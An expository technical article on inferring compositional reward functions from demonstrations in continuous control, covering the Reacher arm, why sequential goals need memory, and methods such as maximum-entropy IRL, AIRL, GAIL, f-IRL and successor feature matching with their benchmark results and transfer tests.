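# Inferring compositional reward functions from behaviour in continuous control

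## Background: rewards, behaviour and tasks made of parts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward, a number that scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Roboticists use IRL because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a formula for it. Researchers who study animals or human decisions use it to find out what reward their subjects are pursuing.

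Many robot tasks have parts. A robot may have to do one thing before another, choose between two acceptable ways of finishing, or change course when something intervenes. Its positions and forces also vary continuously, so nobody can list every situation it might meet. Both facts make the reward harder to infer.

### The vocabulary, on a two-jointed arm

The Farama Foundation's *Reacher* is a simulated two-jointed robot arm that must bring its free end, the fingertip, close to a target. At each time step the controller chooses an *action*, which consists of two numbers between −1 and 1 that give the torques at the two hinges. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For this arm, it consists of the joints' angles and angular velocities and the target's position. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action.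 A physics engine implements this rule in the simulator, while a real arm's dynamics depend on its masses, motors and friction. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

The *reward* in Reacher has two terms. One is minus the distance from fingertip to target, and the other is minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action, which penalises large torques. If the fingertip is 0.1 metres from the target and the torques are 0.5 and 0, the reward for that step is −0.1 − 0.025 = −0.125.

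The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Much of what follows uses Q\*(s, a), the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that choosing the action with the highest Q\* in each state gives an optimal policy. If two actions tie, either will do.

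A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, define the problem more exactly for continuous spaces. Given an expert's policy and a Markov decision process without a reward, the problem is to find a reward under which that policy is optimal.

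In practice the observer never has the expert's whole policy, only a finite set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded trajectories of states and sometimes actions. The problem is then to find a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, or nearly so, given these demonstrations and the environment without its reward. Some methods require a formula for the dynamics, while others only require running the robot or a simulator.

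A more direct use of demonstrations is to copy the policy. The standard method, behaviour cloning, fits a function from recorded states to the expert's actions, without using a reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy reproduces the expert's right turn at a particular junction but has no examples to copy at junctions the expert never saw. An observer who infers the reward may find that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that applies to any street.

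If the arm is given a longer second link, the copied torques move the fingertip to the wrong place. The reward, minus the distance to the target, still describes the task correctly, but someone has to train a new policy on the new arm.

Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi (2018) are more cautious in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a second agent with the same environment and goals can use the reward as it is, and that an agent whose situation differs mildly can still use it as a basis. Both claims are safest for the true reward, and an inferred reward may transfer less well. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) note that when demonstrations are scarce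 or come from mixed sources, the learned reward can absorb accidental correlations, and a policy trained on it then often overfits to the expert's data when the dynamics shift. For instance, if the fingertip approaches from the left in every recording, the learned reward may include "being on the left".

Even perfect demonstrations do not determine which reward produced them. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and doubling any reward that fits yields another that fits. Potential shaping (adding bonuses for progress that cancel out along a path) also changes the reward without changing the best policy. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Researchers have dealt with it by choosing the reward that separates the expert most sharply from other policies, choosing the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the evidence, or fixing a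 scale in advance to rule out the zero reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes different IRL algorithms as different principles for picking one reward from the set that fits. The choice does little harm while the environment stays the same, but on a new arm, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can lead to different movements.

### How parts make up a reward

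A *compositional reward* combines simpler parts according to a rule. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put four coloured balls around the Reacher arm and give it tasks that use three forms of composition: order, alternatives and conditions. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, study a fourth form, which pairs a goal with a set of physical conditions. The fifth form is the weighted sum, which the ordinary Reacher reward already uses.

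| Form | Example | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Touch the red, blue, green and yellow balls in that order | The present state and which balls the arm has already touched |
| Alternative | Touch red or green, then blue | The present state and whether the arm has touched either of the first two |
| Condition | Touch blue, but go to red if a "cancel" event occurs | The present state and whether the event has occurred |
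| Weighted sum | Stay near the target and use little torque | The present state and action |
| Pairing | Run at a given speed on ground with a given friction | The present state, the goal and the physical conditions |

These forms can be nested. In the hardest task that Saqur and colleagues set, the arm must go to red or green, then to blue unless a cancel event occurs, then to yellow.

A weighted sum of rewards cannot replace a sequence of goals. The Farama Foundation's *mo reacher*, a variant of the arm with four targets, has one reward component per target, equal to 1 minus four times the squared distance from the fingertip. With equal weights, the sum is highest at the average of the four target positions, so an agent that maximises it moves there and stays, perhaps without touching any target. Changing the weights changes where the agent stops, but no choice of weights makes it visit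 the targets in turn.

Pairing differs from the rest because friction is not usually part of the goal. Experts behave differently on slippery ground, though, so their demonstrations reflect both the goal and the conditions. Gui and colleagues seek a reward that works for new combinations of familiar parts, such as fast running on ice when the observer has seen only slow running on ice and fast running on gravel. The reward they learn scores how closely the learner's states resemble an expert's, so it takes both the goal and the dynamics as inputs.

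### Red, then blue: an example that needs memory

Suppose a fingertip starts at 0.5 on a line and moves left or right in steps of 0.15. The task is to touch a red target at 0.2 and then a blue one at 0.8. The expert takes the shortest route and visits 0.5, 0.35, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. An observer who does not know the task sees this path and looks for a Markov reward, one that depends only on the position and the move.

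The expert leaves 0.5 twice, going left the first time and right the second. If the expert is optimal, each of those moves must have the highest Q\* available at 0.5. But Q\*(0.5, left) and Q\*(0.5, right) are the same on every visit, so they must be equal. A Markov reward can therefore explain this path only if the expert is indifferent between left and right at 0.5. The same is true at 0.35, which the expert also leaves in both directions.

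Because any such reward is indifferent, behaviour that has nothing to do with the task is also optimal under it. The agent could go right at once and reach blue in two steps without touching red, or move back and forth between 0.5 and 0.35 for ever.

If the reward depends on position alone, the result is worse still. Write R(x) for the reward at x and V(x) for the best total obtainable from x. Left and right are equally good at 0.35, so V(0.2) = V(0.5). From either of those two points the expert at some time moves to 0.35, and that move is optimal, which gives

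V(0.2) = R(0.2) + γV(0.35) and V(0.5) = R(0.5) + γV(0.35).

It follows that R(0.2) = R(0.5). The reward at the red target is no higher than the reward at the starting point, so the explanation has lost the first half of the task altogether. (All this assumes that the agent faces no deadline. With a fixed number of steps, the best move can depend on the time left, and the clock then serves as a memory.)

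Copying the policy without memory also fails. The recorded moves at 0.5 and at 0.35 are each split evenly between left and right, so the copy moves left or right with equal probability at both positions. It touches red before blue in only one run out of three. Yet its *occupancy*, meaning how often it visits each state and takes each action there, matches the expert's on average. Both average two visits to 0.5, two to 0.35 and one to each of the other positions. Any Markov reward, added up without discounting until the fingertip reaches blue, therefore gives the expert and the copy the same average total, although the copy usually fails. Kamoutsi and colleagues state the general fact behind this, which is that some memoryless policy is always optimal for a discounted Markov reward, even though the expert who supplied the data may have acted on its history.

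Adding one bit of memory, m, to the state removes the problem. The state becomes the pair (x, m), where m is 0 until the fingertip touches red and 1 from then on. The path is now (0.5, 0), (0.35, 0), (0.2, 1), (0.35, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.65, 1), (0.8, 1), and no pair occurs twice. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving at 0.8 with m = 1, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, going left from (0.5, 0) has value 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and going right has value 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 because it takes two more steps. From (0.5, 1), going right has value 0.9 and going left about 0.73, so the expert's path is the only optimal one.

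The reward is Markov again over this larger state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalises this approach by replacing the single bit with a finite automaton.

Simpler repairs work only for some demonstrations. Adding velocity to the state would distinguish the two visits to 0.5, since the fingertip is at rest on the first and moving right on the second. But if the expert pauses at 0.5 on the way back, the fingertip is at rest on both visits and the difference disappears. Giving the policy the last few positions also fails if the pause lasts longer than that window. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, states that both repairs are valid only when the policy's input is sufficient for the expert's decision.

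The difficulty also arises outside toy examples. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) describes robot tasks in which different histories lead to the same camera image but require incompatible actions, so a memoryless policy has to average them. However, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), people who give demonstrations inevitably draw on earlier observations and unrecorded preferences, even when they try not to. An observer who finds that behaviour depends on history therefore cannot immediately conclude that the task has stages, because the dependence may come from the demonstrator's habits.

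### What continuity changes

On the line, the observer can write V and R as a table with a handful of entries, but a table for the arm would be far too large. Gammelli and colleagues note that planning with a table takes Mⁿ evaluations at every stage, where n is the number of state variables and M is the number of values for each. At 100 values each, two angles and two velocities make 100 million states, and an arm with seven joints would have 10²⁸. Methods for continuous control therefore represent rewards and policies as functions with adjustable parameters, usually neural networks. Actions raise the same problem, because an algorithm cannot find the best torque by comparing infinitely many of them. In such cases, Toro Icarte and colleagues use a method that trains a second network to propose the action.

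Exact planning is also lost in continuous control. Most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and finding the best policy for it. The second step is trivial on the line, but on the arm it takes a full training run that ends somewhere near the optimum. When the resulting behaviour does not match the expert's, the observer cannot easily tell whether the reward is wrong or the training fell short. Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid repeated planning by writing the inverse problem as a linear program. This program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints, so they build the reward from a finite set of features and check a random sample of the constraints. They get guarantees on the error, provided the dynamics and reward change smoothly from one state to the next.

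In continuous control, sub-goals also have to be regions. A real fingertip is never at exactly 0.2, so "touching red" has to mean being within, say, 0.03 of that point. A *labelling function* maps a raw state to facts like this. If the designer doesn't supply one, the algorithm must infer the region's edges from demonstrations, which can be ambiguous. An expert who cared only about speed would turn back at the near edge, 0.23, so one who turns back at 0.2 may be aiming for a smaller region or may just be careful.

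Finally, a continuous path seldom returns to exactly the same state. The fingertip passes through 0.497 or 0.504 on its way back, so the clash between left and right at 0.5 is no longer a strict contradiction. A sufficiently flexible reward could favour left at one of these points and right at the other, and fit the recording perfectly. It would fail on the next recording, where the path passes through different points. In continuous control, a missing memory therefore tends to show up as a poor fit to new demonstrations, and only rarely as a contradiction in the old ones.

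## Learning a single reward function when states and actions are continuous

The most direct way to explain a robot's demonstrations is to learn a single reward function for the whole task, ignoring any parts it may have. The observer adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network r_θ(s, a), which maps a state and an action to a numerical reward, until the demonstrations look like the behaviour of an agent pursuing that reward.

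### The maximum-entropy model

Demonstrators make small mistakes, and a model in which the expert is always exactly optimal gives those mistakes a probability of zero. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed a more forgiving model, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), leaving out discounting, as

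p_θ(τ) = (1/Z_θ) · p(s₀) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp(r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)).

The terms marked p come from the environment, and the constant Z_θ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two trajectories are equally likely under the dynamics alone, and one has a total reward of 3 and the other 2, the first is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second.

An agent that maximises its reward plus its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, also behaves this way when the dynamics are deterministic. Its policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q and V are "soft" values that include future entropy as well as future reward, and V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da.

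Under this model, a reward of zero implies aimless motion, which fits a skilled expert's behaviour badly. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling it implies that the expert chooses more consistently. Potential shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, so a reward and its shaped versions cannot be told apart from behaviour.

To fit the reward, the observer maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations D. Without the terms that do not involve θ, this is

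L(θ) = E_D[Σₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − log Z_θ.

Differentiating Z_θ puts a factor Σₜ ∇r_θ inside its integral, and dividing by Z_θ turns that integral into an average over trajectories drawn from the model itself. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = E_D[Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_{p_θ}[Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)].

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is the list of features, and the gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. Suppose one feature for the Reacher arm is squared torque, and the expert accumulates 2 units per run while a learner that is optimal for the current reward accumulates 5. The gradient for that weight is −3, so the weight falls, which lowers the reward for using torque. With a neural network, the same rule raises the reward where the expert spends more time than the learner and lowers it where the learner spends more.

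### The normalising constant

Z_θ is an integral over every trajectory the robot could follow. On a small grid with known dynamics, an algorithm can compute it by working backwards from the last step. A two-jointed arm that runs for 30 steps needs 60 torques, and even if each torque could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁰ combinations. Working backwards doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a formula for the dynamics and the value of the integral in V(s) at infinitely many states.

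However, the gradient doesn't contain Z_θ. Estimating it requires only samples from p_θ, which a reinforcement learning algorithm can supply by training a learner on the current reward. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Up to a constant, L(θ) equals the expert's expected total reward under r_θ minus the highest expected total of reward plus entropy that any learner can achieve under r_θ. An existing method, maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), uses this fact to alternate one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. But a half-trained learner supplies samples from the wrong distribution, so the reward shifts in response to the learner's errors.

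### Turning a classifier into a reward

Adversarial methods obtain their signal from a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert and not the learner. Fu and colleagues call their version adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In its plain form, the discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy, whose value the algorithm simply fills in, and f is the network it trains. Each round has four steps:

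1. Run the learner and record its states and actions.
2. Train D to tell them from the expert's.
3. Score each of the learner's actions by log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy with that score as its reward.

Since D/(1 − D) = exp(f)/π, the score in step 3 is f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Its expected sum over a run is the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy, which is the maximum-entropy objective with f as the reward. The method doesn't need to compute Z_θ, because the classifier compares exp(f) with π, a density that already integrates to 1, and this comparison fixes the scale of exp(f).

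Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the optimal classifier outputs D = ½. This requires exp f(s, a) = π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy, so f = log π_E. For a maximum-entropy expert, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the optimal f is the *advantage* function, the value of the action minus the value of the state. An agent that maximises f will reproduce the expert on the original robot. But f scores each action by how well it worked on that robot, so on an arm with a longer link the old torques still score highest. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward and a shaping term.

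Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses an ordinary classifier that does not contain π. It brings the learner's occupancy of states and actions towards the expert's, measuring the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D ends at ½, as it does in AIRL, where f still holds the reward information because it has had to cancel π. GAIL's classifier has no such term, so once log D − log(1 − D) is 0 for every state and action, no part of it holds a reward. Its scores are useful during training only because they compare the expert with the current learner, and training produces a policy but no reward function.

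Both methods need demonstrations that include actions, and a robot or simulator to run the learner on. In Fu and colleagues' test with 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant", the expert scored 1538, GAIL 1359 and AIRL 1239. An earlier adversarial design that classified whole trajectories scored only 461 because it overfitted and gave the learner a poor signal.

AIRL did much worse in later tests. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reimplemented it with a different policy optimiser and a reward that depended on the state alone. They gave it between one and sixteen demonstrations and tuned it heavily, but it earned at most 1% of the expert's return on three of four locomotion tasks and 19% on the fourth. They also point out that AIRL's gradient is biased before convergence, because it matches the maximum-entropy gradient only if the learner is already optimal for the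 current f. Some of the gap in return may come from the changed optimiser and reward, but if so, AIRL is sensitive to its implementation and therefore hard to rely on.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that AIRL must keep sampling from the current policy, so it can't work from a fixed dataset. A discriminator can also saturate, which means it separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's so completely that small improvements by the learner barely change its output. *PDM* (2026), a paper on legged robots, says early saturation can be reduced with objectives based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another.

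### Matching where the expert goes

Ni and colleagues' own method, f-IRL, takes only the expert's states, without actions. It can even start from a density that an engineer writes down, such as a bell curve around a goal. It learns a reward r_θ(s) for which the maximum-entropy learner's distribution over states, ρ_θ, matches the expert's, ρ_E. The "f" refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The gradient of the chosen divergence is

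∇L_f(θ) = (1/αT) · cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

where α is the weight on entropy, T is the length of a run, h is a decreasing function fixed by the choice of divergence, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, h(u) = −u. Suppose some of the learner's runs pass through many places that the expert visits more often than the learner does. A descent step raises the reward of the states that are common in those runs.

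The algorithm trains a learner on the current reward, estimates the density ratio, updates r_θ and repeats. When it has only samples from the expert, it uses a discriminator, but only to estimate the ratio. The reward is a separate network, and it doesn't become uninformative as the learner improves.

Ni and colleagues tested this by discarding the original policy and training a new one from scratch on the final reward. With one demonstration per task, the new policies reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, with the same kind of state-only reward, reached 93%, 92%, 96% and 79%, so matching states exactly adds little by this measure. The gap was larger between the policies from the original training, where f-IRL with forward Kullback–Leibler divergence reached 82% on Ant and maximum-entropy IRL reached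 54%.

Each reward update requires a round of reinforcement learning, though the learner can continue from where the previous round ended. The gradient is also weak when the learner is far from the expert, because very few of its trajectories reach the states the expert visits. Ni and colleagues therefore include expert trajectories when computing the covariance, which speeds up learning but biases the gradient until the learner's distribution matches the expert's.

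### Matching successor features without an adversary

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) removes the search for a reward. Let φ(s) be a list of features of a state s. The *successor features* ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of those features after an agent takes action a in state s. If the reward is a weighted sum φ(s)·w, the expected return is ψ(s, a)·w.

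An adversary would choose the reward weights w, of limited length, that maximize the expert's return minus the learner's. The exact solution points in the direction of the expert's average successor features minus the learner's. Suppose the features measure time near a red ball and time near a blue one, and the expert's totals are 3 and 5 while the learner's are 4 and 2. The weights are then proportional to (−1, 3), so the policy update pushes the learner away from red and towards blue. The algorithm recomputes w after every policy update.

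The method can learn from a single demonstration that doesn't include actions. It produces a policy but no lasting reward, because the difference that defines w shrinks to zero as the learner succeeds. An observer therefore can't use the learned reward to understand what the expert is pursuing or to retrain on a different arm.

The method imitates well. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tasks, with one demonstration per task. Each run took about two and a half hours on one A100 processor. On Quadruped Run it scored 672, against 434 for a state-only adversarial method, 175 for IQ-Learn, which learns soft Q-values directly, and 52 for behaviour cloning. With a weaker policy optimiser it scored 706, while the adversarial method fell to 107. It lost on Cheetah Run, 649 to 782. The features must be rich enough to express the expert's reward, and nobody can check this in advance. The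 learner still has to find the right states by exploration.

### Recent comparisons

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran most of these methods on the same tasks with one demonstration each. They also introduced PIRO, which follows the likelihood gradient but penalises large changes to the reward between rounds. If policy optimisation is exact and there are finitely many actions, a suitable penalty guarantees that the likelihood never falls. The practical version for continuous control uses an adjustable penalty instead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

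| Method | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5926 | 5525 | 3633 | 12266 | – |
| GAIL | 997 | 4158 | 3536 | 1299 | 3–14 |
| AIRL | 991 | 73 | 14 | 2251 | 5–8 |
| f-IRL | 980 | 244 | 362 | −1 | 16–85 |
| ML-IRL | 5383 | 4795 | 3316 | 11873 | 93–166 |
| PIRO | 5967 | 5644 | 3362 | 12587 | 96–178 |

The two likelihood methods perform much better than the others on three of the four tasks but need much more computation per iteration. GAIL is the best on Hopper. The f-IRL results are hard to believe, because Ni and colleagues reported about 94% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah from one demonstration, while here the same method scores below zero on the same demonstrations. The later team standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may explain part of the drop.

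*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFIRL, a newer method that recovers the reward without alternating between reward and policy updates. LFIRL first fits the demonstrations with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise step by step. This policy provides the gradient of log π_E with respect to the action. Because log π_E = Q − V and V does not depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q. It determines Q up to an offset b(s) for each state, and the reward then follows from r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). Adding b(s) to Q adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is potential shaping. The demonstrations do not determine b, so LFIRL chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and sets the value of terminal states to zero.

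The rewards LFIRL recovered had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards across six tasks, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.66 for AIRL. On Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has four subtasks to complete, LFIRL took 1.9 hours, AIRL 9.6 and ML-IRL 18.4. Six of the nine methods, including LFIRL, had their lowest correlation on this task. This is consistent with a single reward function being poorly suited to a task made of parts, although Franka Kitchen differs from the other tasks in many other ways.

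The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours likelihood-based methods over adversarial ones for recovering a reward. It comes from two teams that share several members, each testing its own algorithm, so the margins should be treated with some caution. Adversarial training is still widely used when the goal is only imitation. *PDM* describes discriminators that roboticists use to keep a robot's movements close to recorded motion, and *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports expert-level performance from one or a few demonstrations that don't include the expert's actions.

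### Red, then blue, with a reward for position

One of Ni and colleagues' experiments comes close to a task with two sub-goals. They gave f-IRL a target density for the fingertip of a two-jointed arm, with two equal bell curves centred on two goals. f-IRL matched this density more closely than the adversarial methods did. But a density does not specify the order in which states are visited. An arm that visits one goal in half its runs and the other goal in the rest could produce the same density as an arm that visits both in every run. As *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) observes, it is easy to construct different policies with identical distributions over states.

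Suppose the line from 0.2 (red) to 0.8 (blue) ends at red, each run stops at blue, and there is no discounting. Then the only memoryless policy with the expert's occupancy is the copy that flips a coin at 0.5 and at 0.35, which touches red first in only a third of its runs. A maximum-entropy learner with a reward for position is memoryless, so it approaches this policy as it gets closer to matching the expert.

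The learned reward is also wrong. Under the coin-flipping policy, the expert's path involves four even choices and has probability 1/16, while going straight from 0.5 to blue involves one and has probability 1/2. In the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, so this factor of 8 means that the learned reward gives the demonstration ln 8 ≈ 2.08 less in total than the shortcut that skips red.

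One such reward gives 0 for arriving at red, −0.69 at 0.35 and at 0.5, and −5 at 0.65. It reproduces the coin-flipping policy, except that the learner turns back from 0.65 less than 1% of the time. The reward at blue can take any value, because every run arrives there exactly once. An agent that maximises this reward without the entropy term goes straight to blue, which gives a total of −5, compared with −7.08 for the route through red.

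The other methods do no better. The demonstrations contain as many moves to the left as to the right at 0.5, so even with a discriminator that takes moves as input, AIRL's f settles at ln ½ for both. The expert and the coin-flipping policy have equal successor features for any features of position, so the difference between them, which should correct the learner, is zero. Discounting helps a little because it gives more weight to the expert's early moves. With γ = 0.9, the memoryless policy that matches the expert's discounted occupancy touches red first in 46% of runs. More demonstrations of the same path change none of these figures, because the average counts stay the same.

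## Separating the reward from the dynamics of the training environment

Some tasks need no memory, and a reward for position or posture describes them completely. Even for these tasks, a reward learned on one robot can fail on another because it may encode the first robot's dynamics. Potential shaping shows how this information enters the reward.

### How potential shaping breaks transfer

Choose any function Φ of the state, the *potential*, and add its discounted change to the reward r:

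r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into −γΦ(s₁). All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that, without knowledge of the dynamics, no other kind of addition is sure to preserve the best policy.

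Suppose an agent starts at A, where action 1 leads to B and action 2 leads to C. B and C are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them. The reward is 1 per step in C and 0 in A and B, and γ = 0.9. C therefore has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so at A, action 2 has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and action 1 has a value of 0. We then shape this reward with Φ(C) = 10 and Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 0.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
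|---|---|---|
| Action 1 at A, leading to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Action 2 at A, leading to C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Staying in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Staying in C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Action 2 is still worth 9, but the expert now receives the whole amount immediately for choosing action 2 at A. An observer who sees the expert choose action 2 cannot tell the two rewards apart.

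If the effects of the actions are then swapped, so that action 1 leads to C and action 2 to B, an agent with the true reward switches to action 1. An agent with the shaped reward still takes action 2, receives its reward of 9, and stays in B for ever, earning nothing under the true reward.

The failure occurs because the shaped reward is attached to a state and an action. If the observer had stored it as a function of the state and the next state, the reward of 9 would be attached to the move from A to C, and the agent would choose action 1 to make that move after the swap. But most IRL methods for continuous control learn a function r(s, a). AIRL's plain discriminator converges to the expert's advantage function, which is the true reward shaped with the expert's value function as the potential. In the example, the advantage at A is 0 for action 2 and −9 for action 1, so it fails in the same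 way after the swap.

### AIRL's split between reward and shaping

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to give the discriminator a function with two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is the reward and takes only the state as input. The network h supplies a shaping term. The observer trains the two together inside the discriminator, then discards h and trains new policies on g alone.

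If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's value function. This has the same form as f, so g can converge to r and h to V. In the example, g cannot represent the payment of 9, because g(A) is the same whichever action the agent takes. h must therefore represent the difference between the actions, which leaves g(C) exactly 1 above g(B).

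To state what they were after, Fu and colleagues defined a *disentangled* reward. A reward r′ is disentangled with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if r′ and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. They then proved two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state:

- **Theorem 5.1.** Suppose the training dynamics are decomposable (defined below), and IRL finds a reward r′(s) that depends only on the state and yields the expert's policy there. Then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.
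- **Theorem 5.2.** If a reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, it depends only on the state.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 starts from the fact that two rewards with the same maximum-entropy policy have Q-functions that differ only by some function F(s), so r′(s) = r(s) + γE[F(s′)] − F(s), where E is the average over next states. Since r(s) and r′(s) do not depend on the action, E[F(s′)] cannot either. With deterministic dynamics, F must therefore be equal at all states reachable from s in one step.

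Decomposability extends this equality to the whole environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Linking is transitive, so if s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is linked to s₃. Dynamics are *decomposable* if all states are linked. F is then constant, and r′ equals r plus a constant, which doesn't change the best policy as long as the agent cannot shorten or lengthen its run.

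The three-state example is not decomposable. A leads to both B and C, which links them, but nothing leads to A. The observer could set the reward at A to 5 without changing the expert's choice, since the agent leaves A at once whichever action it takes. In a new environment where the agent can wait at A, this reward would make it stay there forever, collecting 5 per step. If the training environment had already offered a waiting action, A would lead to all three states, and the expert's choices would fix the reward at A relative to the others. More generally, Fu and colleagues suggest adding a waiting action at every state of an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other.

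The theorems cover only rewards that depend on the state alone, which excludes many robot rewards. Reacher's torque penalty depends on the action, so Theorem 5.1 does not cover the ordinary Reacher reward. If the arm must touch things in a set order, the state has to record what it has already touched. The theorems also assume that a state means the same thing in both environments. If g takes joint angles as its input and the new arm has a longer link, the same angles put the fingertip somewhere else, and even a perfectly recovered g(s) rewards the wrong posture. To avoid this, the observer has to include the fingertip's position in g's inputs.

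### Transfer tests in a maze and on a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, in which taking any action in one particular state gives a reward of 1. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and this reward still produced optimal behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. When the reward could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, which produced behaviour only slightly better than random actions in the new environment.

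They then tested transfer in two continuous environments by changing each environment and training a new policy on the reward already learned. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The way round the wall is on the left in the original maze and on the right in the changed one. In the other, the simulated ant first learns to run forwards, and two of its front legs are then shrunken and disabled for the test.

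| What carries over | Return in the altered maze | Return with the altered ant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory classifier, reward for states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier, reward for states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, with no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | Takes the old, blocked route | Does not move forwards |
| AIRL, reward for states | Reaches the goal consistently | 130.3 |

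With AIRL's state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that was not in the expert demonstrations. The intact ant had run sideways. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy trained on the learned reward reached only about 41% of that.

Making the reward depend only on the state also lowers performance on the original robot. In imitation tests without any change of environment, AIRL scored 1840 on HalfCheetah with a reward that depended on state and action, and 892 with one that depended only on state.

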